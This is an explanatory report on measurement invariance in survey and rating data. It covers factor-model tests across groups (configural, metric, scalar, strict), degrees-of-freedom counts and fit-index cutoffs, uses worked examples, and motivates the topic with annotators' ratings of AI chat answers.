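# Measurement invariance across respondents, and what its failure does to pooled preference ratings

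## What it means for an item to measure the same thing in different people

Developers of AI chat systems often ask annotators to rate how helpful a model's answers are. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third may look for advice that someone could act on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Position* and describe these readings as different constructs sharing a label. If all three annotators rate an answer 5 out of 7, they have not made the same judgment, and the average of their ratings is hard to interpret.

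Psychologists and survey researchers call the missing property measurement invariance. A question is measurement-invariant across groups when people at the same level of the thing measured give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. The idea is much older than AI and developed in intelligence testing and attitude surveys. Researchers who wanted to compare men with women, or Germany with the United States, first had to find out whether the questionnaire worked the same way in both groups.

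### Constructs, items and latent variables

A construct is the property researchers want to measure, such as job satisfaction or the helpfulness of an answer. They can't observe it directly, so they use several items, each a single question or rating scale. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, give the example of attitudes toward immigration. Respondents rate their agreement with three statements on a 7-point scale: immigrants should be welcome, they should get support on arrival, and the country should encourage them to come. Answers to the three items tend to rise and fall together, and a statistical model accounts for this with a latent variable (or factor), an unobserved quantity on which all three depend.

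Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, distinguish the latent variable from the construct. The latent variable is a mathematical object that the analyst creates, and each respondent can receive an estimated score on it. The construct is a theoretical idea that gets its meaning from its place in a theory, and nobody can receive a score on it. This distinction is important later in this report because the statistical tests apply only to latent variables.

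### The model and the definition

The usual model for one item and one latent variable is a straight line. For a person in group g:

answer = intercept_g + loading_g × latent value + residual

The intercept is the expected answer when the latent value is zero. The loading is how much the expected answer changes when the latent value rises by one unit. The residual is everything else that affected this person's answer to this item, and it averages zero. The model is an ordinary regression, except that the predictor is unobserved. The subscript g means that each group may have its own intercept and loading.

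In the full model, the questionnaire is described by the intercepts, the loadings, the residual variances and the pattern of which items depend on which latent variable, while the people are described by the average and spread of the latent variable. Wu and colleagues report that researchers agree groups may differ in that average and spread without violating invariance (and those differences are usually what researchers set out to find).

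The general definition does not require a straight line at all. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, takes it from the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh, who introduced it in 1989:

F(answer | latent value, group) = F(answer | latent value)

F stands for the distribution of answers. The definition means that once you know a person's latent value, learning which group the person belongs to does not help you predict the answer. It applies to right-or-wrong test questions as well as rating scales. Meredith cautions that invariance always holds with respect to a particular grouping, so an item that is invariant between the sexes may not be invariant when each sex is also split by age.

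For the straight-line model with normally distributed scores, the definition is equivalent to equal intercepts, loadings and residual variances in all groups. The third condition is the least obvious, and Lubke, Dolan and colleagues (2003), in *On the relationship between sources of within- and between-group differences*, explain it with an admission test. Suppose a college requires a certain level of ability but can only see test scores. In the group with the noisier scores, it will admit more people who fall short of that level and reject more people who reach it, even if both groups have the same intercept and loading.

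### A worked example

Suppose two groups of employees answer the item "I am satisfied with my job" on a scale from 1 to 7. In group A the intercept is 4 and the loading is 1. In group B the intercept is 3.5 and the loading is 0.5.

| Latent satisfaction | Expected answer, group A | Expected answer, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
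| +2 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The two lines cross at −1, where both groups have an expected answer of 3. At +1 the expected answers are 5 and 4. Because the people being compared are equally satisfied with their jobs, this one-point gap must come from how the groups turn satisfaction into a number on the form. If only the intercepts differed, the lines would be parallel, and adding a constant to every answer from group B would remove the gap. Here the loadings differ too, so no single constant works, because the gap widens as satisfaction rises above −1 and changes direction below it.

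A researcher sees people's answers but not their latent values, and so can misjudge how groups compare. Suppose both groups have an average latent satisfaction of 0, but group A's mean answer is 4 and group B's is 3.5. Group B then wrongly appears less happy at work. If group B's latent average were instead +1, with group A's still at 0, both mean answers would be 4 and would hide the real difference. Leitgöb and colleagues warn about both kinds of error.

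Comparisons of relationships can also be wrong. If an extra year of experience raises satisfaction by 0.2 in both groups, the expected answer rises by 0.2 in group A but only 0.1 in group B. Someone who regressed the answers on experience would wrongly conclude that experience has half as much effect on satisfaction in group B.

### Four things that look similar

Group B may score lower because its members really are less satisfied. In that case both groups share one line, and group B's members sit lower on it. Invariance is the condition for reading a difference in scores as a difference between people. It does not require people to agree or to score alike.

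Random error comes from slips such as misreading a question, or hesitating between 4 and 5 and picking one. These slips cancel out over many respondents, but the gap in the example would remain. With a million employees in each group and an average satisfaction of 0 in both, the means would still be 4 and 3.5.

Liu, Harbaugh and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*, define response style as a tendency to answer on some basis other than the content of the item. Some people favor the ends of the scale, while others avoid them. Some agree with nearly everything, which researchers call acquiescence, and others disagree with nearly everything. van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen (2016), in *Clusters of cultures*, give a simple example in which two countries hold equally traditional family values, but respondents in one agree more readily with whatever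 the interviewer reads out, so that country scores as more traditional.

Response style is hard to place on this list because it is also one of the causes of non-invariance. If a style is more common in one group, people at the same latent level answer differently depending on their group, which the definition of invariance rules out. Liu and colleagues showed this by simulating answers to four items about confidence in mathematics for two populations, modelled on American and Hong Kong students, with 3,000 respondents in each. The items were invariant by construction. They then altered some of the answers to reflect response styles. A simulated American with the extreme style who would have answered 1, 2, 4, 3 on the four-point scale now answered 1, 1, 4, 4, and a simulated Hong Kong student with the opposite style answered 2, 2, 3, 3. The altered data fitted the invariant model much worse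 and gave distorted loadings, although nobody's understanding of the items had changed.

The simulation pushes the two groups in opposite directions, which is close to the worst case. The real survey behind it gives some support for that choice. In that survey, 20 per cent of the American students chose only end points on all four items, and more than 10 per cent of the Hong Kong students chose only middle ones. Some of those students may really have held extreme or moderate views.

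Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They had no settled attitude but answered anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. For these respondents, the item has no latent value to measure, which is different from measuring another construct.

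### Why consistency is not enough

Asking a question again can reveal non-attitudes, because the person's answers change, but it may not reveal that someone reads the item differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will rate the same answer the same way next month, so, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, consistency checks alone will not detect the problem. The ratings express a genuine preference, but about something other than what the developer intended.

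Reliability compares a measurement with itself. An examiner who marks history essays by their handwriting will give nearly the same marks on a second reading, and a colleague with the same habit will agree with them. Neither kind of agreement shows whether the marks measure knowledge of history. Response styles can also be reliable. *Validity of Three IRT Models*, an article on measuring and controlling them, cites earlier research in which they were stable over time and consistent across questionnaires.

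### A shifted scale or a different construct

"Non-invariance" covers two different situations. In one, people understand the item the same way but use the numbers differently, so their scale is shifted (a different intercept) or stretched (a different loading). In the other, they understand the item differently and are answering about different things. The intercept and loading of a single item do not show which situation applies.

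Group B's line in the example was 3.5 + 0.5 × latent value. Here are some ways in which it could have come about:

- Group B's members think about job satisfaction just as group A's do, but they are cautious with the form, so that any difference in satisfaction shrinks by half on paper.
- They take the item to be about pay, and their answers follow satisfaction with pay point for point. If satisfaction with pay rises on average by half a unit for each unit of job satisfaction, the line is the same.
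- Half of them answer exactly as group A does, and the other half have no view and mark 3 whatever happens. The average of 4 + latent value and 3 is again 3.5 + 0.5 × latent value.

The expected answers are identical in every case, but the remedies are very different. Researchers can rescale the answers of cautious people, but rescaling can't turn a rating of satisfaction with pay into a rating of satisfaction with the job. Answers from people without a view are better left out.

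A failed invariance test cannot by itself establish a difference in meaning, because in Liu and colleagues' simulation invariance broke down while the construct stayed the same. The literature is not careful about this. Lubke and colleagues stipulate that a factor is the same across groups only if it has exactly the same conceptual interpretation, and they conclude that its relations to the items must be identical. Unequal loadings then mean a different factor by definition. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, write that when strict invariance fails one must conclude that respondents attach different meanings to the items. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, use the better, more cautious wording that non-invariance "suggests" a different structure or meaning.

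Passing an invariance test does not prove that items measure the same thing in different people either. Wu and colleagues argue that it shows, at best, that the latent variables are equivalent, which is weaker than showing that the constructs are. With the three immigration items, for example, German respondents might think of refugees while American respondents think of farm workers. If the meaning of all three items differed between the countries in the same way, the loadings and intercepts could be equal even though the items measured attitudes toward different groups of people.

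A loading that changes sign between groups points to a difference in meaning more strongly than some other patterns do, because it is hard to attribute to caution in filling out the form. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues found such changes in the European Values Study, a survey of attitudes in 47 European countries. They grouped the countries by how answers to 15 items on family and gender roles varied together, and fitted separate models to a mostly Western and a mostly Eastern group. One item stated that "what most women really want is a home and children". In the Western group, its standardised loading was −0.49 on a factor where high values meant support for equal roles, so agreement counted as a traditional view. In the Eastern group, the loading was +0.26, and people who agreed with the item also tended to agree that men should take equal responsibility for the home.

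Acquiescence, the general habit of agreeing, accounted for much of that reversal. When the researchers added a second factor for it, the loadings became −0.57 in the Western group and −0.10 in the Eastern one. The signs now matched, but the item strongly indicated traditional views in the West and barely indicated them in the East. So the difference seems to have come partly from response style and partly from the item's meaning. The exact figures are not fully reliable, because the researchers did not formally test invariance between the groups, and none of the models reached the level they wanted on one of their two measures of fit.

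### Where the idea came from

Factor analysis began with Charles Spearman's work in 1904, and its users worried early on about whether factors found in a population would reappear in a subgroup of it. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, some of them looked for ways to rotate the factors of different groups to match as closely as possible. Rotation could make groups look alike without testing whether they were. In 1971, Karl Jöreskog introduced a way to test this by fitting one factor model to several groups at once and checking which parameters could be equal.

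Research on test bias led to the same problem. Researchers wanted to know whether a question was harder for members of one group than for equally able members of another, a pattern now called differential item functioning. Mellenbergh's definition and an earlier definition of an unbiased test by Frederic Lord both come from this research.

Meredith connected the two in 1993, in his presidential address to the Psychometric Society. He started from the scores of 86 women and 71 men on 12 cognitive tests. A three-factor model fitted the scores well only if he allowed the sexes to differ on some tests in ways the common factors did not explain, which troubled him. He then worked out which equalities in a factor model are needed for invariance. He argued that fair selection for jobs or college places requires equal residual variances as well as equal loadings and intercepts. He also suggested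 that bias probably comes from latent variables irrelevant to what the test's makers wanted to measure.

Meredith wrote in theorems, and most applied researchers learned about invariance from Vandenberg and Lance's *A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature* (2000). They called invariance a "logical prerequisite" for comparing groups and observed that organisational researchers rarely tested it. They then compared the existing advice, reviewed published applications and proposed a single sequence of tests. The review is probably so well known because it turned a scattered technical literature into a procedure people could follow. Van De Schoot and colleagues name it as the summary of the twentieth-century work, and *A Review of Measurement Equivalence in Organizational Research*, written some twenty years later to update it, describes it as highly cited. According to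 Wu and colleagues, 99 per cent of the studies that Vandenberg and Lance examined had tested whether loadings were equal, but only 12 per cent had tested the intercepts, which must also be equal for a comparison of group means to be valid.

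## The sequence of tests set out by Vandenberg and Lance

Vandenberg and Lance recommended an order for eight tests. In each test, the researcher requires some part of the factor model to be equal across groups and checks whether the model still fits the data well. Some tests concern the questionnaire and others concern the people who fill it in, and much of the confusion about the sequence comes from mixing up the two.

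### What a researcher needs first

The researcher should name the groups before looking at the answers. Someone who compares men with women, then old with young, then a dozen regions will eventually find a split for which invariance fails by chance. Forming groups from the answers is worse, because people who marked 6 or 7 on an item differ on that item from people who marked 1 or 2, however well the item works.

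Each construct needs several items. With a single item, researchers cannot tell whether a group scores lower because its intercept is lower or because its members are less satisfied. Two items are too few to estimate a one-factor model without extra assumptions. Three items yield six variances and covariances, and the model has six unknowns, so it normally fits perfectly whether or not it is true. Four items yield ten variances and covariances for eight unknowns, so four is the minimum for testing whether the model fits a single group.

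Every group also needs enough respondents. If a group is small, its loadings and intercepts are estimated so imprecisely that the tests can miss a large difference between groups, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that invariance holds. The number of respondents needed depends on how many items there are and how strongly they relate to the factor.

Theory or earlier research should determine which items belong to which factor in the model. Researchers usually fit this model to each group separately before they combine the groups. If it fits badly in every group, the later steps compare loadings from a model that doesn't describe any group's responses.

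### The quantities under test

For a model with one factor, three equations connect what the researcher can calculate from the answers (on the left) with what the model contains (on the right):

mean of item i = τ_i + λ_i × κ

variance of item i = λ_i² × φ + θ_i

covariance of items i and j = λ_i × λ_j × φ

Here τ is an item's intercept, λ its loading and θ its residual variance. For the people in a group, κ is the mean of the latent variable and φ is its variance. Any of these five may differ between groups. Σ is the table of variances and covariances among the items.

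| Test | Constraint for groups A and B | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Equal covariance matrices | Σ_A = Σ_B | items and people together |
| Configural invariance | same pattern of zero and non-zero loadings | items |
| Metric invariance | λ_A = λ_B for every item | items |
| Scalar invariance | also τ_A = τ_B for every item | items |
| Equal residual variances | also θ_A = θ_B for every item | items |
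| Equal factor variances | φ_A = φ_B for every factor | people |
| Equal factor covariances | φ_12,A = φ_12,B for each pair of factors | people |
| Equal factor means | κ_A = κ_B for every factor | people |

From the metric test onward, the researcher fits the model to both groups at once, adds the new constraint, and compares the fit with and without it. A constraint can never improve the fit, so the decision depends on how much worse a fit is acceptable, and methodologists disagree about the cut-off.

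### Whether to start with the covariance matrices

Jöreskog, who introduced factor analysis of several groups at once, recommended first testing whether the groups' covariance matrices are equal. The reasoning is that if all the variances and covariances match, there are no differences between the groups for a factor model to explain, and the researcher can treat them as one population. Vandenberg and Lance kept this test first in their sequence.

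Bengt Muthén and Barbara Byrne objected to treating the test of equal covariance matrices as a necessary first step. In practice, its result often contradicts those of the later tests. Sometimes it doesn't reject equality, but a later test still finds a loading that differs. This can happen because, with five items, the first test compares fifteen variances and covariances at once and can miss a single real difference. At other times it rejects equality, although the later tests find no significant difference in the loadings or residual variances.

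The second kind of contradiction can arise even without sampling error. If job satisfaction varies more in group B, then φ is larger there, and so are all the variances and covariances. The test then fails even though each item works identically in both groups. The test can also pass when the intercepts are very unequal, because Σ does not include the item means. Since neither result settles whether the items are invariant, a researcher loses little by leaving the test out. Current software tends to omit it too. Mplus is a widely used statistics program, and its *Testing for Measurement Invariance* describes an automatic procedure that covers only the configural, metric and scalar models.

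### The same pattern, then the same loadings

Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors in every group, though the sizes of the loadings can differ. The test fails if, for example, employees in one group answer five questions about work as a single topic, while employees in the other separate satisfaction with the work itself from satisfaction with pay. A single satisfaction score then has no counterpart in the second group. According to *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023), the number of factors differed between the groups in nearly half of the comparisons where configural invariance failed. A poor fit can also mean that the model was wrong for every group, so researchers first fit the groups separately.

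Passing the configural test gives the researcher a baseline model but does not yet allow a comparison of numbers between the groups. The metric test adds the requirement that each item's loading be the same in both groups.

The covariances between items can be used to test whether the loadings are equal across groups. Suppose three of the items have loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 in group A, where φ is 1. Their covariances are then 0.8 (first and second item), 0.5 (first and third) and 0.4 (second and third). If group B has the same loadings but its members vary more on the factor, so that φ is 2, all three covariances double, to 1.6, 1.0 and 0.8. But if group B's covariances are 1.6, 0.4 and 0.32, no value of φ can produce them with the same loadings. The two covariances that involve the third item are too small, and a loading of 0.2 for that item, with φ at 2, would explain both.

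If metric invariance holds, a one-unit difference in satisfaction has the same size in both groups, and researchers can compare how strongly satisfaction depends on experience or predicts resignations. If it fails, such comparisons can mislead, as in the earlier example of satisfaction and experience. Researchers should not go on to full scalar invariance either, because equal intercepts would then only mean that two lines with different slopes meet at zero. (Many researchers continue with the items that do pass, an approach known as partial invariance.)

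The test of metric invariance can't detect a difference between groups that changes every loading in the same proportion. If people in group B are cautious on every item, so that all their loadings are half the size, the covariances are exactly what they would be if the loadings were equal and satisfaction varied half as much in group B. The model then fits with equal loadings and a smaller spread of satisfaction in group B, so metric invariance passes.

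### Why the intercepts need their own test

Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts across groups. Researchers long treated this step as optional, but Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, argued against skipping it. They start from the premise that if two groups differ on an item only because they differ on the factor, the gap should be larger on items with higher loadings.

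Suppose that group A is on average half a unit more satisfied with its work than group B, and that the loadings are equal:

| Item | Loading | Gap if only satisfaction differs | Gap in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with my job | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| I enjoy my work | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| I look forward to going to work | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| I would choose this job again | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
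| My pay is fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The gaps on the first four items are proportional to the loadings. The gap on the pay item is 0.60 larger than satisfaction can explain, and this excess is the difference in intercepts. Perhaps group A earns more. A researcher who averaged the five answers would report a gap of 0.49, of which satisfaction accounts for only 0.37.

A test of the loadings would not have caught this, because loadings come from how answers vary together within each group. Everyone in group A can give a higher answer to the pay item without changing those covariances. Wicherts and Dolan give the example of a mathematics test with three parts, one of which also requires language skills. If one group has weaker language skills on average, its members will score lower on that part than equally good mathematicians in the other group, and an analysis that leaves out intercepts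 may miss the bias.

Wicherts and Dolan also reanalysed a 2004 study by Te Nijenhuis and colleagues of whether the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children, was suitable for the children of immigrants from Turkey, Morocco and the former Dutch colonies. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues had checked individual questions for differential item functioning, looked at whether the test predicted school grades equally well, and compared factor loadings across groups. The results were good, and they judged the test "highly, though not perfectly, valid" for immigrant children. They had not compared the intercepts. When Wicherts and Dolan did so, they concluded that the bias was quite severe. The original study was otherwise thorough, but its other checks did not make up for the missing comparison. Wicherts and Dolan suggest that a test which underestimates a group by a third of a standard deviation,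 or 5 IQ points, would generally count as unsuitable for important decisions about schooling.

An unequal intercept does not always mean that an item is badly written. In Spain and the Netherlands, men had a higher intercept than women on Information, the general-knowledge subtest of an adult intelligence test. Wicherts and Dolan connect this with other evidence that men do better on general knowledge. The difference may be real and worth reporting in a study of general knowledge, but it is bias when the aim is to measure the broader verbal ability that Information shares with other subtests. Similarly, the extra 0.60 on the pay item is useful in a study of pay.

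If loadings and intercepts are both equal, researchers can compare the groups' average level on the latent variable, but they still need some care because the scalar test, like the metric test, can miss a bias. Suppose that all five items had a loading of 1 and that a habit of agreeing added half a point to every answer in group A. The gaps would be proportional to the loadings, so the data would pass the scalar test, and group A would appear half a unit more satisfied. Including items with the opposite wording, such as "I often think about quitting", can expose the problem, because a habit of agreeing raises answers to them whereas real satisfaction lowers them.

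### Equal residual variances

The next test also requires the residual variances to be equal across groups, a condition called strict invariance. As Wicherts and Dolan explain, a residual contains random error plus anything specific to the item. A larger residual variance in group B may therefore mean that its members answered more carelessly, or that the item also measures something else on which they differ among themselves.

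Methodologists disagree about whether this step is necessary. Wicherts and Dolan follow Meredith in requiring it and do not pursue a model with equal loadings and intercepts but free residual variances. Others regard the requirement as too strict and of little interest, since a factor model estimates each group's residual variances separately and accounts for them in comparisons of latent means or slopes.

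Each position makes sense for different uses of the data. Equal loadings and intercepts are enough to compare average answers, because residuals average zero. Unequal residual variances become a problem when researchers use the raw answers to select individuals, as in the admission test described earlier, or to calculate correlations. Suppose latent satisfaction has a variance of 1 and correlates at 0.6 with years of experience in both groups, and the item's loading is 1. With a residual variance of 1 in group A and 3 in group B, the raw answers correlate with experience at about 0.42 in group A and 0.30 in group B, a difference that arises only because group B's answers are noisier.

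### The tests of real differences

The remaining tests concern the people, who may differ without any violation of invariance.

Unequal factor variances mean that one group varies more than the other on the latent variable. For example, job satisfaction may vary little within a single firm but widely across an industry. Researchers can report this difference as a finding once the loadings are equal. Correlations shrink when people differ little from one another, so correlations between latent variables are easier to compare across groups if the factor variances are equal. If the variances are unequal, it is safer to compare slopes.

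The test of factor covariances applies when the questionnaire measures several constructs, such as job satisfaction and commitment to the employer. A difference in covariance between groups may mean that satisfied people tend to be committed in one group and much less so in the other. Comparing the variances first helps, because a covariance depends on them. With a covariance of 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 if both constructs have a variance of 1, but only 0.25 if both have a variance of 2.

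Researchers often begin a study to find out whether factor means differ, for example whether employees in one country are happier at work than those in another. Comparing means requires equal loadings and intercepts but not equal factor variances or covariances, so researchers can still compare the averages of two groups when one group is more varied. They therefore don't need every earlier test in Vandenberg and Lance's sequence to hold before comparing means, although a rejected metric test does block later comparisons.

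### Counting the degrees of freedom

A model's degrees of freedom are the number of observed statistics it is fitted to minus the number of parameters the researcher estimates. They count the ways the model can fail to fit the data, and readers can use them to tell which constraints the researcher actually imposed.

In an example with five items, one factor and two groups, each group has 5 means, 5 variances and 10 covariances, for a total of 40 sample statistics.

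| Model | Quantities estimated | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 30 | 10 |
| Metric | 26 | 14 |
| Scalar | 22 | 18 |
| Strict | 17 | 23 |
| Strict, with equal factor variances | 16 | 24 |
| Strict, with equal factor variances and means | 15 | 25 |

In the configural model, each group has its own 5 intercepts, 5 residual variances, 4 loadings and 1 factor variance, for a total of 15 free parameters. Only 4 of the 5 loadings are estimated because the latent variable has no natural unit, so the researcher sets one by fixing the loading of a reference item at 1 in both groups. The choice of reference item matters if some items turn out not to be invariant. The latent variable has no natural zero either, so the researcher also fixes its mean at 0 in each group. Subtracting the two groups' 30 free parameters from the 40 observed means, variances and covariances leaves 10 degrees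 of freedom.

The metric model replaces two sets of 4 loadings with one shared set. This leaves 4 fewer quantities to estimate, so the degrees of freedom rise to 14.

At the scalar step, replacing 10 separate intercepts with 5 shared ones raises the degrees of freedom by 5, to 19, and estimating group B's latent mean uses one, which leaves 18. In the earlier models, both latent means had to be fixed at 0 because, with separate intercepts, the data could not show whether a higher average answer in group B came from its intercepts or from its latent mean. Once the intercepts are held equal, the difference in average answers must come from the latent means, so the researcher keeps group A's at 0 and estimates group B's. The Mplus guide sets up its scalar model in the same way.

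Leaving group B's mean fixed at 0 is an easy mistake. The model would then have 19 degrees of freedom and would require both equal intercepts and equal mean satisfaction across the groups. If the groups differed in satisfaction, the model would fit badly, and the researcher would wrongly blame the items.

Holding the residual variances equal across groups removes 5 more free parameters, which brings the total to 23 degrees of freedom. Holding the factor variance equal and holding the factor mean equal each remove one more. A model with a single factor has no factor covariance to test.

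Readers can use these counts to check published work. *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* checked 302 invariance tests from 128 studies in six journals on psychological assessment. In about a quarter of the articles, at least some of the reported degrees of freedom did not match the model described, and mismatches were more common at the metric and scalar steps. Some mismatches may be typing errors, but in other cases the researchers may have tested a different model from the one they reported, and readers can't tell which from the article.

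### The same people at different times

Vandenberg and Lance illustrated their methods with a longitudinal example, which compares occasions instead of groups. An employee who rates her training in the first week and again a year later may have changed her opinion of it or her idea of what good training is. If the loadings and intercepts are equal on both occasions, researchers have better grounds for interpreting a change in the average rating as a change of opinion.

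The model must now let the residuals of the same item covary across occasions, and the Mplus guide shows how to do this. A person's answers are related over time even apart from the factor, because whatever is peculiar to an item tends to persist. Someone who dislikes the word "loyal" will still dislike it next year. With five items on two occasions, the configural model has 29 degrees of freedom instead of 10, and the metric and scalar steps still add 4 each.

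### Ordered answer categories

So far the model has treated answers as if they could take any value. But respondents choose from a few ordered options, and the distance between neighbouring options may vary on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A common solution is to assume that each respondent has an underlying continuous reaction to the item and picks an option according to where that reaction falls. The points at which people switch from one option to the next are called thresholds, and they replace the intercept.

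An item with four options has three thresholds. Suppose the underlying reaction has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Group A's thresholds are −1, 0 and 1, and group B's are −1, 0 and 2. Only the top threshold differs, so group B's members need a much stronger reaction to choose "strongly agree". About 16 per cent of group A will choose it, but only about 2 per cent of group B. An intercept describes this difference poorly because it shifts all answers up or down together. Scalar invariance for ordered answers therefore means that all thresholds, as well as the loadings, are equal across groups. With five such items, there are 15 thresholds to compare instead of 5 intercepts.

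When answers are ordered, the metric model in the middle of the sequence may be unavailable. For such answers, the Mplus guide lists only the configural and scalar models under weighted least squares, a common method of estimation, because the data cannot determine the metric model. The underlying reaction has no unit of its own. If a researcher doubled an item's loading, its thresholds and the standard deviation of its residual in group B, the model would predict exactly the same answers. A difference in loadings therefore cannot be distinguished from a difference in units unless something else fixes the unit. Under maximum likelihood, another method of estimation, the metric model is available because the program sets all residual variances to 1 in every group. This assumes that those variances are equal, which the researcher might have wanted to test.

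### What researchers ran and what they skipped

Five years after Vandenberg and Lance's review, most researchers who tested invariance still didn't test whether intercepts differed. Wicherts and Dolan cite a count of 110 studies published in psychology journals in 2005 that tested invariance with factor models. Only 27 of them tested intercepts. In 69 of the studies, the researchers claimed in the abstract that invariance held, mostly based on equal loadings, but only 16 of those studies had ruled out a difference in intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan suspect that teaching is partly to blame, because many courses on these models leave out the analysis of means.

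Those figures cover only researchers who ran some kind of invariance test. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* reports that psychologists rarely run these tests and report them poorly when they do. It also finds frequent violations of invariance, so some of the comparisons that nobody tested are probably distorted.

In a follow-up article in 2002, Vandenberg warned against unquestioning faith in the method and called for research on how well the tests detect the differences they are meant to detect. Twenty years later, Somaraju, Nye and Olenick surveyed newer techniques in *A Review of Measurement Equivalence in Organizational Research* and proposed a classification of the possible sources of non-invariance, which the original sequence had largely left unaddressed.

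## Deciding whether an equality constraint has failed

Even when every item works identically in both groups, two samples give different estimates, so some loss of fit is normal. Researchers have to decide whether the loss is larger than chance would produce and whether it is large enough to matter; the oldest test addresses only the first question.

### The chi-square difference test

A factor model implies particular means, variances and covariances for the items. The chi-square statistic is the distance between these and the observed values, multiplied by roughly the number of respondents. McNeish and Wolf (2023), in *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs*, describe it as a test of exact fit. If the model is exactly right, the statistic equals the degrees of freedom on average, and its standard deviation is the square root of twice the degrees of freedom.

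Two models are nested if adding constraints to one produces the other. For example, constraining the loadings in the configural model to be equal across groups produces the metric model. To test the added constraints, the researcher subtracts the chi-square and degrees of freedom of the less constrained model from those of the more constrained one. If 20 added constraints all hold in the population, the chi-square difference averages 20 and exceeds 31.4 in 5 per cent of samples. A difference above 31.4 is therefore evidence that at least one constraint is false.

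The result depends heavily on sample size, so with large samples the test can reject equality over a trivial difference. Suppose one item's intercept differs between two groups by 0.05 points on a 7-point scale, and its residual standard deviation is 1. For a single constraint, the expected chi-square is 1 plus the square of the difference divided by its standard error. With 200 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.1 and the expected chi-square is 1.25, well below the 5 per cent critical value of 3.84. With 20,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the expected chi-square rises to 26, so the test will almost certainly reject equality.

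With only 50 people in each group, the standard error is 0.2, and the test will miss a difference of 0.3 points about two-thirds of the time.

### Measures of approximate fit

Because of this, most researchers also look at indices that describe how large the misfit is:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of misfit that the model removes compared with a baseline model in which the items are unrelated, so 1 is the best value.
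- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the square root of the excess of chi-square over the degrees of freedom, divided by the degrees of freedom and by the average number of respondents per group, so 0 is the best value.
- The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies, and again 0 is best.

*Enhancing Model Fit Evaluation in SEM* (2023) gives the usual standard for a single model as a CFI above 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.06, though many researchers accept a worse fit.

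These indices can disagree. In *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting*, Goos, Bakker and colleagues (2026) fitted one-factor models to seven measures from Many Labs, a series of projects in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology studies. They counted a CFI above 0.90, or an RMSEA or SRMR below 0.08, as adequate. Before they added any equality constraints, five of the seven models passed on SRMR, four on CFI and none on RMSEA.

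RMSEA can improve when a researcher adds a constraint. The chi-square cannot fall, but RMSEA divides the misfit by the degrees of freedom, which the constraint increases. In one of the seven models, constraining the loadings to be equal improved RMSEA from 0.145 to 0.119, although the difference test rejected their equality.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers look at how much a fit index changes when equality constraints are added to a model. The best-known limit is a CFI drop of 0.01, from Cheung and Rensvold's *Evaluating Goodness-of-Fit Indexes for Testing Measurement Invariance* (2002). They simulated two groups with invariant items, added equality constraints, and recorded the changes in 20 indices. They recommended the change in CFI, along with two less common indices, because it depended on neither sample size nor model complexity. Since the simulated items were invariant,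 0.01 describes how far CFI may fall by chance, and is little evidence of how reliably the rule detects a real difference.

Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (2008), simulated data that were not invariant. They also found the fit indices much less sensitive to sample size than chi-square, but a CFI limit of 0.002 seemed to work well in their analyses. The stricter limit suits their purpose, which was to find a value that would detect violations.

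Fang Fang Chen's 2007 rule combines several fit indices and comes from two simulations in which loadings, intercepts or residual variances differed between groups. SRMR reacted more strongly to unequal loadings than to the other differences, so the rule sets a separate SRMR limit for each step. Sanseverino, Sacchi and Ghislieri (2026), in *A Self-Determination Perspective in Healthcare*, state the rule as a CFI drop of at most 0.01, an RMSEA rise of at most 0.015, and an SRMR rise of at most 0.030 for loadings or 0.015 for intercepts. *The relevance of basic psychological needs and subject interest as explanatory variables* gives the SRMR limit for intercepts as 0.010, so researchers who cite Chen's rule may be applying different limits.

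Leslie Rutkowski and Dubravka Svetina proposed a looser limit in 2014 after simulating international surveys with many groups. They allowed a CFI drop of 0.02 and an RMSEA rise of 0.03 when testing loadings, but kept the CFI limit at 0.01 for intercepts. Researchers who quote only the 0.02 limit can easily misapply it to intercepts or to studies with few groups.

### One published table under several rules

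Han and Cao (2026), in *Learning engagement and creative self-beliefs in generative AI-supported design education*, surveyed art and design students at two Chinese institutions, with 573 students at one and 256 at the other. The questionnaire covered five constructs, including confidence in writing prompts for AI systems and engagement in coursework. They reported these results:

| Model | Chi-square | df | CFI | RMSEA | Chi-square change | p |
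|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 793.43 | 530 | 0.965 | 0.035 | | |
| Equal loadings | 819.33 | 550 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 25.03 on 20 df | 0.200 |
| Equal intercepts | 900.19 | 570 | 0.956 | 0.037 | 88.92 on 20 df | below 0.001 |

(The changes do not exactly match the result of subtracting one chi-square from another because Han and Cao corrected them for answers that were not normally distributed.)

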